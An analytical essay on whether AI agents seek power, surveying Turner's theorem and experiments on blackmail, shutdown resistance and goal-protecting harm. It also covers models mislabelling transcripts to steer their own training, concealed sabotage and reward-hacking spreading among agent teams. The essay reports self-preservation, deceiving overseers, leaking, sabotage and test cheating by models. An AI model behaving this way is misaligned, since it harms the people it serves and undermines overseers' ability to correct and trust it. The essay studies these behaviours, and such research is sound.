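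*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of this argument. In its model, an agent moves between states, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and must choose between a left path that leads to one end state and a right path that leads to a choice of three. If the values of the four end states are random draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right path three times in four. The theorem relies on this symmetry. For any set of values that makes the left end state best, swapping that state's value with each of the other three in turn produces three new sets of values that make the right path best.

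Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the total reward that the best policy collects from s onwards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the step before. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and converts the rest into an average per step. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power is 1/2 after the left path, which is the average of one draw, and 3/4 after the right path, which is the average of the highest of three draws.

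If the left end state represents the agent being switched off, most reward functions favour staying on. The theorem applies only to rewards defined over states, so it does not cover agents like the twitching robot, whose utility depends on its past actions.

The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left the connection to trained systems for later work. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended parts of the theory to slightly suboptimal agents. But Turner also came to make the more basic objection that reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, and the finished model need not value reward or plan optimally for anything.

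Counting reward functions is also a poor guide to which goals training will produce, because developers do not pick goals at random. The theorem shows that keeping options open is best for most possible goals. But suppose training is ten times as likely to make the left end state a model's favourite as any one of the others. The left path is then best 10 times in 13.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

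The best-known experiments are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In another, a supposed rival company asked it for confidential documents. The experiments varied whether the agent faced replacement and whether the company's new direction conflicted with a goal in the agent's instructions, which was usually to serve American interests.

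| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, the only harmful act was a single leak by one model, so the threats and conflicts caused the behaviour. But the table does not show one drive common to all the models. In the replacement-only version, the emails stated that the new system had the same priorities. An agent that cared only about its goal would have had little reason to object, and GPT-4.1 did not object, but Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 86 per cent of the time. In their reasoning, some models doubted the emails' account of the new system,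 while others wrote that self-preservation was critical.

Anthropic came closest to testing Omohundro's prediction that agents with different goals will converge on the same means. It gave Opus 4 four pairs of opposing goals, one goal at a time, and the model leaked documents under all eight. The rate ranged from 84 per cent of runs for a goal about individual autonomy to 2 per cent for one that put ethical principles first. Opposite goals did lead to the same act, but the researchers had closed off the alternatives and supplied the means, so the model had no chance to find a common means by itself.

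The scenarios were also artificial. The researchers repeatedly revised their prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more, and they warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a fact because the prompt includes it. When they asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was a test. This suggests that artificial scenarios may understate the problem, though a model's stated conclusion may not have determined its action.

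### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a simpler explanation for another apparent case of self-preservation, which came from a Palisade Research test. In the test, a model works through maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown. Some models had interfered with the shutdown.

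The DeepMind researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediately going ahead as non-compliance. Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time without advance instructions about shutdown, and 84 per cent of the time when told beforehand to allow it. When the instructions stated that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths.

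In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning treated the shutdown as part of the puzzle. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the test offers little evidence of a survival drive but does show a risk of accidents. Palisade's own clarifications reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Palisade has agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task.

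A commenter objected that staying on to finish a task is exactly what one would expect from instrumental reasoning, and that a clear instruction only outweighs that reasoning. The DeepMind side agreed that the behaviour was instrumental in this narrow sense, but distinguished it from a general tendency, learned in training, for a model to preserve itself whatever the task. They thought the narrow kind was much safer, because a user who can set the goal in words can also limit it. The commenter doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in advance, and expected the tendency to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

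Unclear instructions explain less of Anthropic's results. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent, and one against disclosing confidential information cut leaks from 96 to 75 per cent. However, neither instruction was explicitly given priority over the assigned goal. Giving instructions that priority brought Gemini from 84 to 100 per cent, and it would be worth trying in the blackmail scenario.

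### Weighing a goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied how a model's choice to do harm for its goal depends on what is at stake. They tested one fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms included deception, coercion, sabotage and withholding help, each at three levels of severity.

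First they had the model compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another. From its answers they gave each goal a score for importance, G, and each harm a score for severity, H. They then presented the conflicts in a few lines of text and measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer. The lean, D, is the logarithm of the odds of choosing harm, so 0 means a 50 per cent chance and 2 means about 88 per cent. They fitted a simple formula:

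D ≈ α + β_G × G − β_H × H

The formula explained 56 per cent of the variation among conflicts not used to fit it. Goal importance alone explained 23 per cent, and harm severity alone explained 30 per cent. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the accompanying harm explained little more of the variation. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was worse, as a system that weighs outcomes would be. However, these are forced choices, with the weaknesses already described.

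Next, the researchers had the model act on its answer by calling one of two tools. It took the harmful action always or nearly always in 135 of the 252 conflicts, and almost never in 62. In some runs the researchers inserted an answer themselves. The model then took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after an inserted harmful answer, and about 3 per cent of the time after an inserted refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager take this as a sign that choices carry over into actions, unlike the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman tested as incentives. The result is also some evidence against the consequentialist account, because how strongly the model favoured an answer without the insertion made little difference to whether it followed through. A system that weighed the outcomes again before acting should often have reversed an answer that it would hardly ever have given.

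The researchers then placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional workplaces.

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| One-page scenario, answer by letter | 37.5% |
| One-page scenario, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| One-page scenario, answer by tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, facts and harmful option both stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, facts shown but option left to infer | 25.4% |
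| Mailbox, facts left to find | 2.8% |

Adding a story made the model more likely to refuse. On the fitted trend, if it chose harm 99 per cent of the time in a conflict without a story, it would do so about 8 per cent of the time with one. Requiring it to respond with a tool call made harmful choices more likely again.

In 84 per cent of the runs in the last row, the model neither did the harm nor refused. About a sixth of the remaining runs were harmful. (One author checked 30 runs by hand and agreed with the automatic classification in 25.) The harm rate is therefore low more because the model failed to work out the situation than because it showed restraint, and a more capable model might get further. The results are weak evidence of planning, because this model often took a harmful route that the researchers pointed out but seldom found one for itself.

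### Changing only the consequence

An agent that plans will change its actions when the odds of an outcome change. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models for this. They gave the models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The models had to label whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

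In one version, the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the prompt instead stated that developers would train against the "compliant" transcripts, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts and the correct answers were the same in both versions.

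This is the best evidence from these experiments that a predicted outcome can determine what a model does. Both versions described a training process and differed only in the direction of its effect, so a general suspicion of being in training cannot explain the result. The Claude models were also protecting a value, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. When Lynch and colleagues let the models decline to label a transcript, the Claude models mostly refused, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases.

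The task required little planning, because the prompt stated the consequence and the model only had to pick a label. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 mislabelled between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent of transcripts in the first version. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so these rates do not mean that the other models are less consequentialist.

In a longer simulation, several models interfered with an experiment they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In 12 of the 20 runs, it remarked that it might be in a test, so some of this behaviour may have been a response to the test.

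### An AI character in a story

Language models learn from a great deal of fiction in which threatened machines turn on people. A model in Anthropic's scenario might blackmail the executive because such stories usually continue that way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think this is largely what happened with Claude 4 (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Its safety training had been mostly ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar setting with tools it fell back on what it had learned from text about AI.

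The researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though a planner's choice should not depend on its name. Misbehaviour also fell after they trained models on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

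The stories may have changed the model's values as well as the role it played, so their effect is weaker evidence than the effect of the name. Jaipersaud and Creager found that a fictional setting made Qwen less harmful, which also complicates the interpretation. Developers have since almost eliminated blackmail by newer Claude models in the original test, though some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 per cent.

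Imitation could also explain why models sometimes protect one another. In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep other models running, and the researchers suggested the models might be copying the human instinct to protect others. Saving another system does not obviously help a model with its own task, so standard instrumental reasoning would not predict it.

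### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It also received instructions not to write code specially to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models showed the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

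Some of this cheating looks like planning to get code accepted, since agents who had seen no cheating seem to have learned what would pass and acted on it. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they were not told this and had no earlier work to look at. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent.

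But agents that cheated only to win acceptance should not have copied a cheat that failed to win it. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat both gives permission and demonstrates a method that works. Thirty agents working alone had found the method, so it cannot have been very hard to find. The example therefore probably also changed what the agents treated as normal.

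How often agents cheated depended heavily on context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. An honest teammate's warning cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the record carried no labels, but when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the warning. Imitation explains the spread better than planning does, though wanting to pass helps explain how the first cheats arise. A forecast based on a single agent's goals would have missed most of the cheating.

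### Separating planning, role-play and persistence

An agent that harms someone to protect a goal may be planning for an outcome, playing a familiar role or persisting with a task after it should have stopped. Persistence can also involve some planning, but only for the current task. Any of these could produce the same blackmail email, and a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which one did. Three changes to the blackmail scenario would help distinguish these explanations.

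| Change to the scenario | Planning for a lasting goal | Playing a role | Over-persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat can no longer prevent the replacement | Blackmail stops | Blackmail continues | Blackmail stops |
| The agent has already finished its task | Blackmail continues | Blackmail continues | Blackmail stops |
| The names and plot no longer resemble stories about AI | Little change | Blackmail falls | Little change |

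In separate studies, reversing the consequence changed Claude's labels, finishing the maths ended resistance to shutdown, and changing the AI's name changed how often it misbehaved. These results come from different models in different situations, and none of the studies made all three changes to one scenario.

A further test would block the harmful action after the agent had chosen it. A consequentialist should then look for other ways to reach the same goal, including ways the researchers did not set up. Anthropic saw hints of this in 2025, when one model wrote to the executive's wife instead of threatening him and another revealed the affair to the whole company. Both models still relied on the affair, which was the only secret the researchers had planted.
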